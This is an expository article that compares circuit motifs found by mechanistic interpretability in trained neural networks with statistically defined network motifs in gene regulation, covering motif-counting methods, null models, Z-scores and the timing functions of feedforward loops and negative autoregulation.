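# Circuit motifs in trained neural networks and network motifs in systems biology

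## What do biologists and neural-network researchers mean by a motif?

A motif is a small pattern of connections that occurs many times in a larger network. Biologists use motifs to study how genes in a cell switch one another on and off. In 2002 Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel gave the word an exact statistical meaning and found that repetitions of three patterns account for much of the gene regulation in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In 2020 a team at the AI company OpenAI applied the idea to patterns that recurred in trained neural networks, which are programs that learn to recognize images or produce text by adjusting very large sets of internal numbers.

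The OpenAI team worked in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. The field usually produces case studies of how one network does a particular task, such as detecting a curve or completing one type of sentence. Some researchers also hope to find laws that hold across all networks. Motifs might provide findings more general than case studies but less general than such laws, provided that the patterns are real regularities and that understanding one helps explain other circuits that contain it. Neither condition is settled, and biologists and neural-network researchers use the word "motif" in different senses.

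### Graphs, genes and neurons

A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, with arrows running from some of them to others. Each arrow can also carry a plus or minus sign to show whether its source raises or lowers the activity of its target. In what biologists call a feedforward loop, node A has arrows to B and C, and B has an arrow to C, so A acts on C both directly and through B. Multiplying the signs along the indirect route gives its net effect. For example, if A lowers B and B lowers C, then more A means less B and therefore more C, so the indirect route has a plus sign. The loop is coherent if the direct arrow has the same sign as the indirect route, and incoherent if the signs differ. Ignoring signs, there are 13 ways to connect three nodes with arrows and 199 ways to connect four.

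Gene regulation fits this scheme well. A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a protein, and the cell starts making the protein by copying the gene into RNA, a process called transcription. Proteins called transcription factors bind to the DNA near a gene and either activate it by speeding up the copying or repress it by slowing the copying down. In a transcription network, each node is a gene or, in bacteria, an operon (a row of neighbouring genes that the cell copies in one piece). An arrow runs from the gene for a transcription factor to each gene the factor regulates, with a plus for activation and a minus for repression. *E. coli* has a feedforward loop of this kind for digesting the sugar arabinose. The transcription factor Crp regulates the gene for a second factor, AraC, and the two together regulate the operon for the enzymes that break the sugar down.

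A neural network is also a graph with signed arrows, but each arrow has a strength as well. Its nodes are units called neurons, arranged in layers. In the image networks discussed here, each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the preceding layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits the later one. Biologists have to discover the arrows of a transcription network by experiment, and most pairs of genes have none. Anyone with a neural network's file can read every weight, but the connections are so dense that a diagram showing only which neurons are connected is nearly uniform. Any pattern is in the sizes and signs of the weights and in what the connected neurons respond to, and the file has no labels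 for what neurons respond to.

In *Zoom In*, the essay that brought motifs into interpretability, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) labelled features by hand. They define a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons and often just one neuron. Based on thousands of hours of inspection, they argue that features typically respond to some property a person can name. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Many of the circuits they studied have fewer than a dozen features.

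Olah and colleagues mainly studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet photographs. Their simplest example is its curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. A curve detector gets most of its input from smaller, cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights between one early detector and one later detector form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each relative position in the image. The positive weights trace out the curve when the two detectors share an orientation, and the weights along the curve are negative when their orientations are opposite. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve lying along a longer one and subtracts evidence for pieces that bend the wrong way. Olah and colleagues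 also set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, following this interpretation, and the result behaved much like the original detectors. This is stronger evidence for the interpretation than the pattern of weights alone.

Other neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. Researchers therefore have to decide what should count as a node, and this has become harder with language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes a circuit in a language model as a sparse part of the model's graph of computations that is responsible for some behaviour. The usual nodes are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones,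 and MLP blocks, the layers of ordinary neurons between them. Other researchers use single neurons, or features extracted by a further round of training. In the models that Li and Subramani compared, using heads and MLP blocks gives between 234 and 1,188 nodes, while using single neurons gives between 229,376 and 350,208. A pattern that recurs at one of these scales may not exist at the other.

### The two definitions

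Biologists define a network motif statistically. *Network motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, 2002), a paper from Alon's group, defines it as a pattern of connections that occurs significantly more often in a network than in comparable randomized networks. The randomized networks, which together make up the null model, keep each node's number of incoming and outgoing arrows but scramble where the arrows lead. Milo and colleagues saw many patterns of three and four nodes recur throughout the transcription networks of *E. coli* and yeast, but rejected them because the randomized networks contained about as many. They acknowledged that their method would miss a pattern that was important to the cell but not unusually frequent.

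The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a circuit motif as "a recurring, abstract pattern found in circuits". It gives two examples. One is equivariance, in which rotating or mirroring the image reorders the neurons' responses. The other is unioning over cases, in which a network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately and then combines them in one unit that responds to either. Milo and colleagues had earlier described network motifs as "recurring, significant patterns of interconnections". Most of the differences between the two ideas follow from the use of "abstract" in place of "significant".

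Biologists identify a network motif by counting a wiring pattern and comparing the count with a null model. A circuit motif, as Olah and colleagues use the term, is an abstract pattern that a researcher recognizes, and neither its size nor its exact wiring is fixed. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 form a family of ten rotated copies and the oriented dog heads form a mirrored pair, yet both are instances of equivariance. A program that lists every arrangement of three or four nodes would not report them as the same thing. Before anyone could count circuit motifs as biologists count network motifs, someone would have to write a rule for which circuits are instances of which motif, and Olah and colleagues offer none. The essay's main text also lists superposition as a motif. In its example, a layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature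 over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This stores features economically, but it is hard to see as a wiring pattern in the sense of the feedforward loop. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, a follow-up article published that December, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write that equivariance can be seen as a circuit motif but also as a larger-scale phenomenon of whole layers, since a given type is widespread in some layers and rare in others.

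The looser definition has the advantage that a circuit motif's description includes its function, since "unioning over cases" describes a computation. A network motif is only a pattern of connections, so biologists must find out afterwards what it does, if anything. But the looser definition gives no reason to think that a pattern is more common than chance, or the habits of the people looking for it, would produce.

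### How the idea crossed over

In 2018 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began explaining individual neurons in terms of their weights. His colleague Gabriel Goh extended the work and discovered the first of what the group would later call motifs, the use of negative weights for specialization. In this motif, inhibition narrows the range of things a neuron responds to. Nick Cammarata then took over, traced much larger and deeper circuits, and made the connection to systems biology, which studies cells as networks of interacting parts. *Zoom In* credits Nikita Obidin and Nick Barry in its acknowledgements with introducing Cammarata to motifs.

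*Zoom In*, published in the online journal *Distill* on 10 March 2020, describes its research programme as a kind of cellular biology of deep learning and, on motifs, cites Alon's textbook on the design principles of biological circuits. It explains that in biology a circuit motif is a recurring pattern in complex graphs such as transcription networks, but it does not mention that biologists test for motifs by comparing a network with randomized ones.

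Olah and colleagues thought it "quite likely" that studying motifs would be important for understanding artificial networks, and added that in the long run it might matter more than studying individual circuits. They reasoned that understanding one motif gives a researcher a start on every graph that contains it. But they thought the field should first build a solid foundation of well-understood circuits.

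"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" offers as evidence patterns seen "over and over" in InceptionV1 and some other models, but it gives no tally, so its forecast about motifs is best read as an informed bet. Finding motifs in neural networks also reverses the biologists' order of work. Alon's group started from a list of all known regulatory interactions in an organism, counted the patterns they formed without needing to know what each instance did, and asked about function afterwards. An interpretability researcher has every weight from the start but cannot see that two circuits share an abstract pattern until someone has worked out what the features in both of them mean. The number of circuit motifs researchers can find therefore depends on how many case studies they have finished.

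### Motif, reuse and universality

A motif is a pattern of connections that recurs with different parts. Other kinds of repetition in neural networks are often mistaken for it. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect a boundary between fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues show that each neuron gets input from two features, one for fine texture and one for smooth, and that each feature excites the neuron on its matching side and inhibits it on the other. Rotating this arrangement of weights gives the detector for the next orientation. The network also has neurons that detect a boundary between colour and black-and-white. Their inputs are entirely different features, but the weights follow the same rotating arrangement. Similarly, in gene networks, the feedforward loop occurs in sets of genes that are not related by descent and do quite different jobs.

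Component reuse means that the same part serves several tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in OpenAI's language model GPT2-Medium. In one, the model is given a text in which Matthew and Robert were at school and Robert gave a ring to someone, and it has to supply "Matthew". In the other, it is given a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one of them. Although the tasks look different, both require detecting a repeated word and then copying the right item from earlier in the text. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78%) mattered for both. The other seven steer the copying. In the name task, three heads inhibit attention to the repeated name and a fourth directly lowers its probability. In the colour task, three other heads direct the model towards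 the right object.

Later work has made it less clear how much such an overlap proves. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five newer models and found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks share most of their components across tasks, related or not. Disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task about as much as disabling its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for the other. Circuits made of single neurons overlapped only between closely related tasks. The two methods also disagreed about which components belong to a circuit, and the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the two methods' circuits for the same task scored 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56 on average.

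This does not overturn the earlier result, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, whereas the shared components that Li and Subramani examined in detail in Llama-3.2-3B were mostly MLP blocks. Merullo and colleagues also point to a third task, comparing the size of two numbers, whose circuit in the smaller GPT2-Small shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names. But a high percentage of shared parts is weak evidence for a shared method unless the percentage is clearly lower for unrelated tasks.

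Universality is the hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form in different models. The circuit for names is a small example. Other researchers first described it in GPT2-Small, and Merullo and colleagues found all of its components in GPT2-Medium. The one difference was that the head that lowers a name's probability attends to all the names in the smaller model but only to the repeated one in the larger. This is an easy test of universality because the models are two sizes of one family. Olah and colleagues show curve detectors in four image networks of different design, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns features, not circuits. They write that establishing that circuits are universal would require finding analogous features across several layers of several models and showing that the same structure of weights connects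 them in each.

Motifs, universality and reuse can each occur without the others. A network might build all its rotated detectors on a plan that no other network shares, so the plan would be a motif without being universal. A circuit for repeated names could be universal without being a motif if every language model contained exactly one copy. Reuse can also make a single circuit look like a motif. If the same few heads serve ten tasks, ten case studies will describe the same pattern, though the network holds only one copy of it. The definition of a circuit motif has no rule against this kind of double counting, but Alon's group had one for network motifs. Milo and colleagues accepted a pattern only if it occurred at least four times with completely different sets of nodes. In the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, they rejected a three-neuron pattern that was significantly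 more frequent than chance because it failed that requirement.

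## How are network motifs found, and where have they been found?

Alon's group published its procedure for finding network motifs twice in 2002, first for *E. coli* alone and then for networks of many kinds. In *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (2002), Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues started from RegulonDB, a database of *E. coli* gene regulation. They added 35 transcription factors from the literature and left out interactions known only from microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. The resulting network had 424 operons, 116 transcription factors and 577 interactions. In 58 of these interactions, a transcription factor regulates its own operon. Removing those leaves 519, the number Milo and colleagues give for *E. coli* in the second paper.

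### Counting the patterns

The program reads the network as a square table with one row and one column per operon, containing a 1 wherever one operon regulates another and a 0 everywhere else. Each 1 represents an arrow in the network. For each arrow, the program finds every third node connected to either end and records which of the 13 three-node patterns the trio forms. To count four-node patterns, it extends each trio by one more connected node. It also corrects for symmetries so that it counts each arrangement only once. The number of possible patterns rises so steeply with size (9,608 for five nodes, including those that leave some nodes unconnected) that most searches stop at three or four nodes.

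The program assigns each trio of nodes to a single pattern, based on all the arrows among them. Crp, AraC and the arabinose operon form a feedforward loop, so the program does not also count them as one node regulating two others, even though the loop contains that simpler pattern. This matters when researchers compare whole profiles of patterns.

### Randomizing the network

To build a randomized network, the researchers start with the real one and repeatedly swap the targets of two randomly chosen arrows. For example, if one arrow runs from A to B and another from C to D, they run from A to D and from C to B after the swap. Every node keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing arrows, but the arrangement of the arrows becomes random.

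Milo and colleagues prohibit swaps that would duplicate an existing arrow, according to their *Supplementary Web material*. Two nodes that regulate each other can trade partners only with another such pair, and a swap of single arrows may not create a new mutual pair, so each node keeps its number of mutual arrows. As a check, the group built randomized networks from an empty table, adding arrows until each node had its proper number, and got identical pattern counts. *On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences* later compared three such methods and concluded that swapping was probably the best choice.

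Holding each node's arrows fixed matters because real networks have hubs, nodes with far more connections than average. Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues, in *Subgraphs in random networks*, worked out how much hubs contribute. Let K be the number of arrows leaving a node and R the number arriving. If the network has E arrows in total, the chance that a given node with K outgoing arrows connects to a given node with R incoming ones is roughly KR/E. A feedforward loop needs three such connections. Multiplying the three chances and adding up over all trios gives the expected number of loops:

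⟨K(K−1)⟩ × ⟨RK⟩ × ⟨R(R−1)⟩ / ⟨K⟩³

The angle brackets mean an average over all nodes. The first factor comes from node A, which sends out two arrows. The second comes from B, which receives one and sends one, and the third comes from C, which receives two. Because K(K−1) grows roughly as the square of K, a few hubs can greatly increase the total. For a randomized yeast network, the formula comes within 3% of 14, the average number of loops found by direct counting. For the World Wide Web, which has very large hubs, it overestimates the number by a factor of almost four.

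If the arrows fell on nodes at random, each factor would shrink to about ⟨K⟩² and the expression to ⟨K⟩³. *E. coli* has 519 arrows and 424 operons, an average of 1.22 arrows per operon, so a network of its size with arrows placed at random would contain about two feedforward loops. Randomized networks that keep each operon's number of connections contain seven on average. Hubs therefore account for a few of the loops, and comparing against these stricter networks avoids counting those loops as a discovery.

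When searching for four-node patterns, Milo and colleagues also adjust the randomized networks until they contain exactly as many of each of the 13 three-node patterns as the real network. Without this restriction, any four-node pattern containing a feedforward loop would look unusually common in *E. coli*, even if the fourth node had been attached at random, because *E. coli* has many more feedforward loops than its randomized versions. They measure the mismatch by dividing the difference between the two counts of each pattern by their sum, then adding up the 13 results. They keep making swaps and accept any that lowers this total. They also accept some that raise it, with a probability that they gradually reduce, so that the process does not get stuck before the total reaches zero.

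### From counts to motifs

Milo and colleagues made 1,000 randomized versions of most networks and 100 of the Web, which is much larger. They counted a pattern as a motif if it met three criteria. First, fewer than 1% of the randomized networks contained it at least as often as the real network did. Second, it occurred at least four times in the real network with completely separate sets of nodes. Third, its count in the real network was more than 10% above the randomized average. In a large network, the randomized counts can vary so little that even a trivial difference meets the first criterion, and the third excludes such cases.

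The Z-score expresses the size of the difference. It is the real count minus the randomized average, divided by the standard deviation of the randomized counts. For the feedforward loop in *E. coli*, the paper gives 40 real occurrences against 7 ± 3 in the randomized networks:

Z = (40 − 7) / 3 = 11

The paper gives a Z-score of 10, which differs from the value calculated with the printed standard deviation of 3 because that figure is rounded. A standard deviation of 3.3, for example, would round to 3 and give a Z-score of 10. The real network's loop count is about ten standard deviations above the mean for its randomized versions. Milo and colleagues call the Z-score a qualitative measure. They estimate the probability from the share of randomized networks that reach the real count, so the randomized counts need not follow a bell curve.

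Shen-Orr and colleagues also split the 40 loops by sign. They found 34 coherent loops against 4.4 ± 3 expected, and 6 incoherent loops against 2.5 ± 2. Only the coherent loops were clearly enriched. About 3% of the randomized networks had as many incoherent loops as *E. coli*, so the incoherent loops would have failed the 1% test that the group later applied.

### The other patterns in *E. coli*

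Only one of the 199 four-node patterns was significant in *E. coli*. Milo and colleagues call it the bi-fan, and it consists of two transcription factors that both regulate the same two operons. The network contains 203 bi-fans, whereas Shen-Orr and colleagues expected 57 ± 14 when they kept only each operon's numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows fixed. Milo and colleagues also held the counts of three-node patterns fixed and expected 47 ± 12, so the excess of bi-fans is not a by-product of the extra feedforward loops.

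The other two patterns that Shen-Orr and colleagues named have no fixed size, so counting trios and quartets cannot find them. In a single-input module, one transcription factor controls a group of operons that have no other regulator, and it either activates them all or represses them all. For example, ArgR alone regulates five operons for making the amino acid arginine. Shen-Orr and colleagues found 24 such groups with at least three operons. Only the large groups were unusual. Those with more than 13 operons contained 68 operons in total, compared with 28 ± 7 in the randomized networks.

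Dense overlapping regulons are regions where a set of transcription factors and a set of operons are densely connected, typically with a different combination of factors for each operon. Shen-Orr and colleagues found them with a clustering program that groups operons sharing regulators, and set thresholds for how large and dense a group had to be. This gave six regions, to which over 70% of the operons connect. Only about one in a thousand randomized networks had as many regions this large and dense. They note that other clustering rules would draw the boundaries slightly differently, so the number of regions is less certain than their existence.

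They also found no feedback loops, apart from transcription factors that regulate their own operons. Over 80% of the randomized networks had none either, so this absence is weak evidence of a design feature. Loops seldom form by chance in a network this sparse, where relatively few nodes have outgoing arrows.

To test whether errors in the data could have produced its results, the group removed or rearranged 25% of the connections at random, and the enrichment in *E. coli* remained highly significant. But later changes to the database were not like random errors. Sanz, Cozzo and colleagues (2012), in *Topological effects of data incompleteness of gene regulatory networks*, point out that the evidence for bacterial regulation comes from very different kinds of experiment, which can leave systematic traces in the network's shape. The 2011 version of the *E. coli* network they used had 1,037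 operons and 2,574 connections, about five times as many connections as in 2002. Beber, Muskhelishvili and Hütt (2016), in *Effect of database drift on network topology and enrichment analyses*, compared 16 versions of RegulonDB and found that many of the network's characteristics changed dramatically between versions.

In data from 2002, 85% of the feedforward loops in *E. coli* were coherent, and Shen-Orr and colleagues thought this suggested a functional design. *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a chapter of the online course Biocircuits, reproduces data that Alon published in 2007, in which the coherent share is about 55%. The finding that feedforward loops are overrepresented has held up better than the finding about how many are coherent.

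### The survey of 2002

Milo and colleagues then applied the same procedure to networks from biology, ecology and engineering. Besides the feedforward loop and the bi-fan, they found several other enriched patterns. In a three-chain, A acts on B and B acts on C. In a bi-parallel pattern, one node acts on two others, which both act on a fourth. In a feedback loop, the arrows form a circle.

| Network | Nodes | Arrows | Enriched three-node patterns (Z-score) | Enriched four-node patterns (Z-score) |
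|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* transcription | 424 | 519 | Feedforward loop (10) | Bi-fan (13) |
| Yeast transcription | 685 | 1,052 | Feedforward loop (14) | Bi-fan (41), one other (4) |
| *C. elegans* neurons | 252 | 509 | Feedforward loop (3.7) | Bi-fan (5.3), bi-parallel (20), one other (6) |
| Seven food webs | 25–92 | 67–984 | Three-chain, in five webs (2.1–7.4) | Bi-parallel, in all seven (5–32) |
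| Five forward-logic chips | 5,844–23,843 | 8,197–34,204 | Feedforward loop (120–400) | Bi-fan (800–4,950), bi-parallel (200–340) |
| Three digital fractional multipliers | 122–512 | 189–819 | Three-node feedback loop (9–38) | Bi-fan (3.8–20), four-node feedback loop (5–25) |
| Web pages in one domain | 325,729 | 1.46 million | Five patterns, four with mutual links (250–15,000) | Not reported |

In the food webs the arrows run from predator to prey, in the electronic circuits they connect logic gates and memory elements, and in the worm they join neurons with at least five synapses between them. Milo and colleagues explain the results by what each network does. Transcription networks and nervous systems carry information from sensors to the parts that act, and both have the feedforward loop and the bi-fan. So do the forward-logic chips, which also process information. Food webs carry energy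 up from the bottom of the food chain, and the feedforward loop is rarer in them than expected by chance. The loop there would be a predator that eats both another predator and that predator's prey, and Milo and colleagues suggest that evolution selects against such direct links across two levels.

Some of the evidence is weaker than this summary implies. The feedforward loop occurs 125 times in the worm's nervous system against 90 ± 10 expected, an excess of about 39%, whereas *E. coli* has almost six times the expected number. Little Rock Lake, one of the five food webs credited with the three-chain, has 3,219 chains against 3,120 expected. On the printed figures, that 3% excess falls short of the 10% the group required. A footnote to the results also lists the feedforward loop among the Web's motifs, with a Z-score of 250. Links between web pages do not carry signals from sensors to effectors,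 so an excess of feedforward loops does not by itself show that a network processes information.

The same supplement covers two networks whose connections have no direction. It also lists their anti-motifs, which are patterns significantly rarer than in randomized networks. In a network of 1,843 yeast proteins that bind to one another, three proteins that all bind each other form a motif, with a Z-score of 48. Three of the six four-node patterns are anti-motifs.

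### Significance profiles and superfamilies

Z-scores from networks of different sizes are hard to compare because larger networks tend to have larger Z-scores. The three digital fractional multipliers have 122, 252 and 512 nodes, and contain 10, 20 and 40 three-node feedback loops. Randomized versions of each contain about one, so the Z-score rises from 9 to 18 to 38 although the circuits are of the same type. Milo and colleagues also saw this effect in *E. coli* when they compared pieces of its network of increasing size. The feedforward loop's share of all connected trios stayed about constant as the pieces grew, while in randomized pieces it fell sharply.

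Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, removed this effect by comparing the relative sizes of a network's Z-scores. They divide the Z-score of each of the 13 three-node patterns by the square root of the sum of all 13 squared Z-scores. The resulting 13 numbers, whose squares add up to one, are called the significance profile. A positive number means the pattern is more common than in the randomized networks, and a negative one means it is rarer. They call a group of networks with similar profiles a superfamily.

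The profiles of *E. coli*, yeast and the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* overlap almost perfectly. In the profiles as reproduced in Biocircuits, the feedforward loop scores +0.5 and three patterns each score −0.5: one node regulating two others, two nodes regulating one, and a chain of three nodes. The other nine patterns score at or very near zero.

The near-perfect match is less informative than it looks, because the swapping procedure itself produces most of it. Swaps preserve the number of arrows into and out of each node, so they cannot change how many pairs of arrows leave the same node, arrive at the same node, or form a two-step chain. A feedforward loop contains one pair of each kind, so in a network with few mutual arrows and no three-node circles, every additional loop means one fewer instance of each of the three two-arrow patterns. Their counts fall short by exactly the number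 of extra loops and vary by the same amount across the randomized networks. If the loop has a Z-score of 10, each two-arrow pattern has a Z-score of −10. Dividing by the root of the summed squares, 20, gives a profile of +0.5 for the loop and −0.5 for each of the other three. Any sparse network with an excess of feedforward loops and few mutual arrows would get the same profile.

The negative values also show how surprising a shortage is, but the shortage may be small. The randomized yeast networks of Itzkovitz and colleagues contain about 12,000 cases of one node regulating two others outside a feedforward loop. Real yeast has only about 60 more feedforward loops than expected, which lowers that number by about 0.5%. The shortfall is about 6% for two nodes regulating one and about 17% for the three-chain. Most instances of all three patterns therefore lie outside feedforward loops, contrary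 to Biocircuits, which takes the negative values to mean that when one node regulates two others, it does so as part of a feedforward loop.

In networks with many mutual arrows, more of the 13 values can vary independently, so the profiles carry more information. Milo and colleagues found several superfamilies:

- transcription networks of microorganisms;
- protein signalling networks, the gene networks that control development, and the wiring of neurons;
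- links between web pages, and social networks;
- word-adjacency networks, which record which words follow which in a text, from different languages;
- power grids, the contacts within folded proteins, and networks whose connections depend on distance in space.

The profiles put transcription networks and the worm's neurons in separate families, although the 2002 survey had stressed that they share motifs. Milo and colleagues explain the microbial family by speed, describing its members as "rate-limited" networks, strongly constrained by the response time of their components. *Response delays and the structure of transcription networks* gives this some experimental support. In simple chains of repressors in *E. coli*, where one factor switches off the gene for the next, each step could add a delay of about one cell cycle, the time a cell takes to grow and divide. A long chain would therefore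 be too slow for a bacterium that has to react quickly to a new food source. This makes the explanation plausible, but it does not show that the delays produced the particular pattern of excess and shortage in the profile.

Later researchers placed other networks in these families, often alongside networks from different subjects. *The immune-body cytokine network defines a social architecture of cell interactions* reported that the network of signalling proteins through which immune cells affect one another fits only the family of social networks and the Web. *The local topology of dynamical network models for biology* computed profiles for 71 models that biologists had built from experiments. The models fell into two groups. The larger resembled the sensory family, in which the feedforward loop is common, and the other, to the researchers' surprise, resembled the word-adjacency networks.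 The researchers also examined whether the size of the models and the way people build them affected the result.

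## What do the motifs in gene networks do?

Alon's group studied what network motifs do for a cell by writing equations for the protein levels in each motif, predicting how those levels would change after a signal, and measuring the changes in living *E. coli*. Most of the predictions concern timing.

### How fast a protein level changes

Let X be the concentration of a protein in a cell. The cell makes the protein at a rate β and loses it in proportion to the amount present:

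dX/dt = β − αX

The loss has two causes. Enzymes break some proteins down, and growth dilutes all of them, because the same molecules end up in a larger volume. The level stops changing when production equals loss, which happens at β/α, the steady level. If production switches on at time zero in a cell with none of the protein, the solution is

X(t) = (β/α)(1 − e^(−αt))

Halfway to the steady level, e^(−αt) equals 1/2, so the response time is

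t½ = ln 2 / α

When production stops, the level decays as e^(−αt) and halves in the same time, so the response time equals the protein's half-life. It does not depend on the production rate β. Doubling the strength of the promoter, the stretch of DNA where transcription of a gene begins, doubles both the production rate and the steady level, so the response time stays the same.

Most proteins in a growing bacterium are stable, so their concentration falls mainly by dilution. The cell's volume doubles in one cell cycle, so the response time is one cell cycle. This is around an hour for *E. coli*, according to lecture notes from the Karin Lab, which is slow for a bacterium whose food supply has just changed. Breaking the protein down continuously would raise the removal rate α and shorten the response time, but the cell would spend energy making protein only to destroy it.

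### Negative autoregulation

Some transcription factors repress their own genes, which is called negative autoregulation. The searches for three-node patterns left out arrows from a node to itself, but these arrows are also far more common than expected by chance. In the *E. coli* network of 2002, 58 arrows return to the operon they came from, whereas only one or two would if the arrows ended on operons at random.

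Suppose a cell needs a protein at level K. Without self-repression, it needs a promoter with β = αK, and the protein reaches K/2 after one half-life. Now suppose that the promoter is ten times stronger and that the protein switches off its own gene on reaching K. The protein rises as though its steady level were 10K, so it passes K/2 early in the climb. Setting X(t) to K/2 with β = 10αK gives

t½ = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − 1/20)]

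If the protein's half-life is 60 minutes, 1/α is about 87 minutes and the response time is about 4 minutes. The protein reaches K after about 9 minutes, and from then on the gene is active just enough to replace the protein lost to dilution as the cell grows.

| Design | Time to reach K/2 | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| Weak promoter, no self-repression | 60 minutes | K |
| Tenfold stronger promoter, no self-repression | About 4 minutes | 10K |
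| Tenfold stronger promoter with self-repression | About 4 minutes | K |

The strong promoter makes the protein concentration rise quickly, and self-repression stops the rise at the right level. Without self-repression, the cell would end up with ten times as much protein as it needs. The excess would waste energy, might be toxic, and would take a long time to dilute once production stopped.

Real repression sets in gradually, which makes the gain smaller. Rosenfeld, Elowitz and Alon (2002), in *Negative Autoregulation Speeds the Response Times of Transcription Networks*, used a production rate of β/(1 + X/k), where k is the level of X that halves production. If repression is strong, X is much larger than k for most of the rise, and the production rate is close to βk/X. Multiplying both sides of dX/dt = βk/X − αX by 2X then gives

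d(X²)/dt = 2βk − 2αX²

X² therefore follows the same equation as an unregulated protein with twice the loss rate. X reaches half its steady level when X² reaches a quarter of its steady level, which takes 0.21 half-lives, or about 12 minutes for a 60-minute half-life. Strengthening the promoter further does not shorten this time, but repression that sets in more abruptly does. For example, if two copies of the repressor have to act together on the promoter, the time falls to 0.06 half-lives.

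The group tested the prediction with synthetic circuits, which are combinations of genes assembled in the laboratory. In one strain of *E. coli*, a repressor called TetR kept the gene for green fluorescent protein off until the researchers added aTc, a chemical that binds TetR and disables it. The protein's glow shows how much of it the cells contain. In the other strain, which Becskei and Serrano had built, a single protein combining TetR with the fluorescent protein repressed its own gene. To start this second circuit with almost no working repressor, the researchers added a limited amount of aTc, which disabled each new repressor molecule until the chemical ran out. They measured the rise from that moment.

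The unregulated gene took one cell cycle to reach half its maximum, and the self-repressing gene took about 0.2 cell cycles. The unregulated strain doubled every 135 minutes and the self-repressing strain every 72, so the times were about 135 and 14 minutes. Expressing them in cell cycles corrects for the difference in growth. Other differences between the strains are unlikely to explain the result, because the self-repressing strain also took a full cell cycle when Rosenfeld and colleagues added enough aTc to disable the repressor.

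The two circuits settled at different levels, whereas the argument for the design assumes that they settle at the same one. Fluorescence per cell levelled off at about 50,000 units in the unregulated strain and about 5,600 in the self-repressing one. The conclusion that self-repression is faster for a given final level therefore relies partly on the equation, in which an unregulated gene with a weaker promoter is just as slow as one with a stronger promoter. That part of the theory is simple and had earlier experimental support.

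Negative autoregulation speeds up only the rise in protein level. After production stops, there is nothing left to repress, and the protein disappears at its usual rate. An extremely strong promoter can also make the level overshoot, because a few minutes pass between the start of transcription and the first working repressor, and by then many more molecules may be on the way. Alon's textbook chapter *Autoregulation* gives a second function, stabilizing protein levels against random variation. A cell that happens to have too much of the repressor makes less of it, and a cell with too little makes more. A transcription factor that activates its own gene instead slows the response and tends to widen the differences between cells, sometimes so much that some cells stay on and others stay off.

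### The coherent feedforward loop

Biologists usually label the nodes of the feedforward loop X, Y and Z instead of A, B and C. Each of the three arrows can activate or repress, which gives eight types of loop. Two of these are much more common than the rest in *E. coli* and yeast. In the common coherent type, all three arrows activate. The loop's behavior also depends on how the promoter of Z combines its two inputs. Z needs both X and Y under AND logic, but either is enough under OR logic.

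Consider AND logic. The cell already contains the X protein, but in an inactive form, and a signal such as a small molecule that binds to X activates it almost at once. X then switches on the gene for Y, and Y accumulates like any other protein, as Yst(1 − e^(−αt)), where Yst is its steady level. Z stays off until Y reaches K, the level it needs to act on the promoter of Z. Setting Y to K gives the delay:

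delay = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − K/Yst)]

With a half-life of 60 minutes, the delay is 60 minutes if K is half of Yst and about 19 minutes if K is a fifth of it. As K approaches Yst, the delay grows without limit.

When the signal stops, X becomes inactive almost immediately. Z needs both X and Y, so its production stops without a similar delay, even though plenty of Y remains. Because the delay occurs only when the signal starts, Alon's group calls the loop a sign-sensitive delay element. A signal that ends before Y reaches K produces no Z, so the loop filters out brief signals.

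A simple chain, in which X activates Y and only Y activates Z, would filter them out too. But Shen-Orr and colleagues pointed out that a chain shuts down more slowly, because Z stays on until Y has decayed from Yst to K. This takes (1/α) ln(Yst/K), or about 139 minutes if K is a fifth of Yst. Lowering K makes a chain switch on faster but switch off more slowly. The best compromise is to set K at half of Yst, which makes both delays one half-life. This is how Rosenfeld and Alon (2003) explain the delay of about one cell cycle at each step of their repressor chains. The direct arrow from X to Z in the loop removes the need for this compromise, because Z switches off at once whatever delay K sets for switching on.

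Brief signals can add up and switch on Z if they follow one another closely. With the same 60-minute half-life and K at half of Yst, one 40-minute signal brings Y to 37% of Yst, which is too little to switch on Z. Y falls only to 29% in the next 20 minutes. If a second 40-minute signal starts then, Y reaches 50% about 30 minutes into it and Z switches on, although neither signal alone was long enough.

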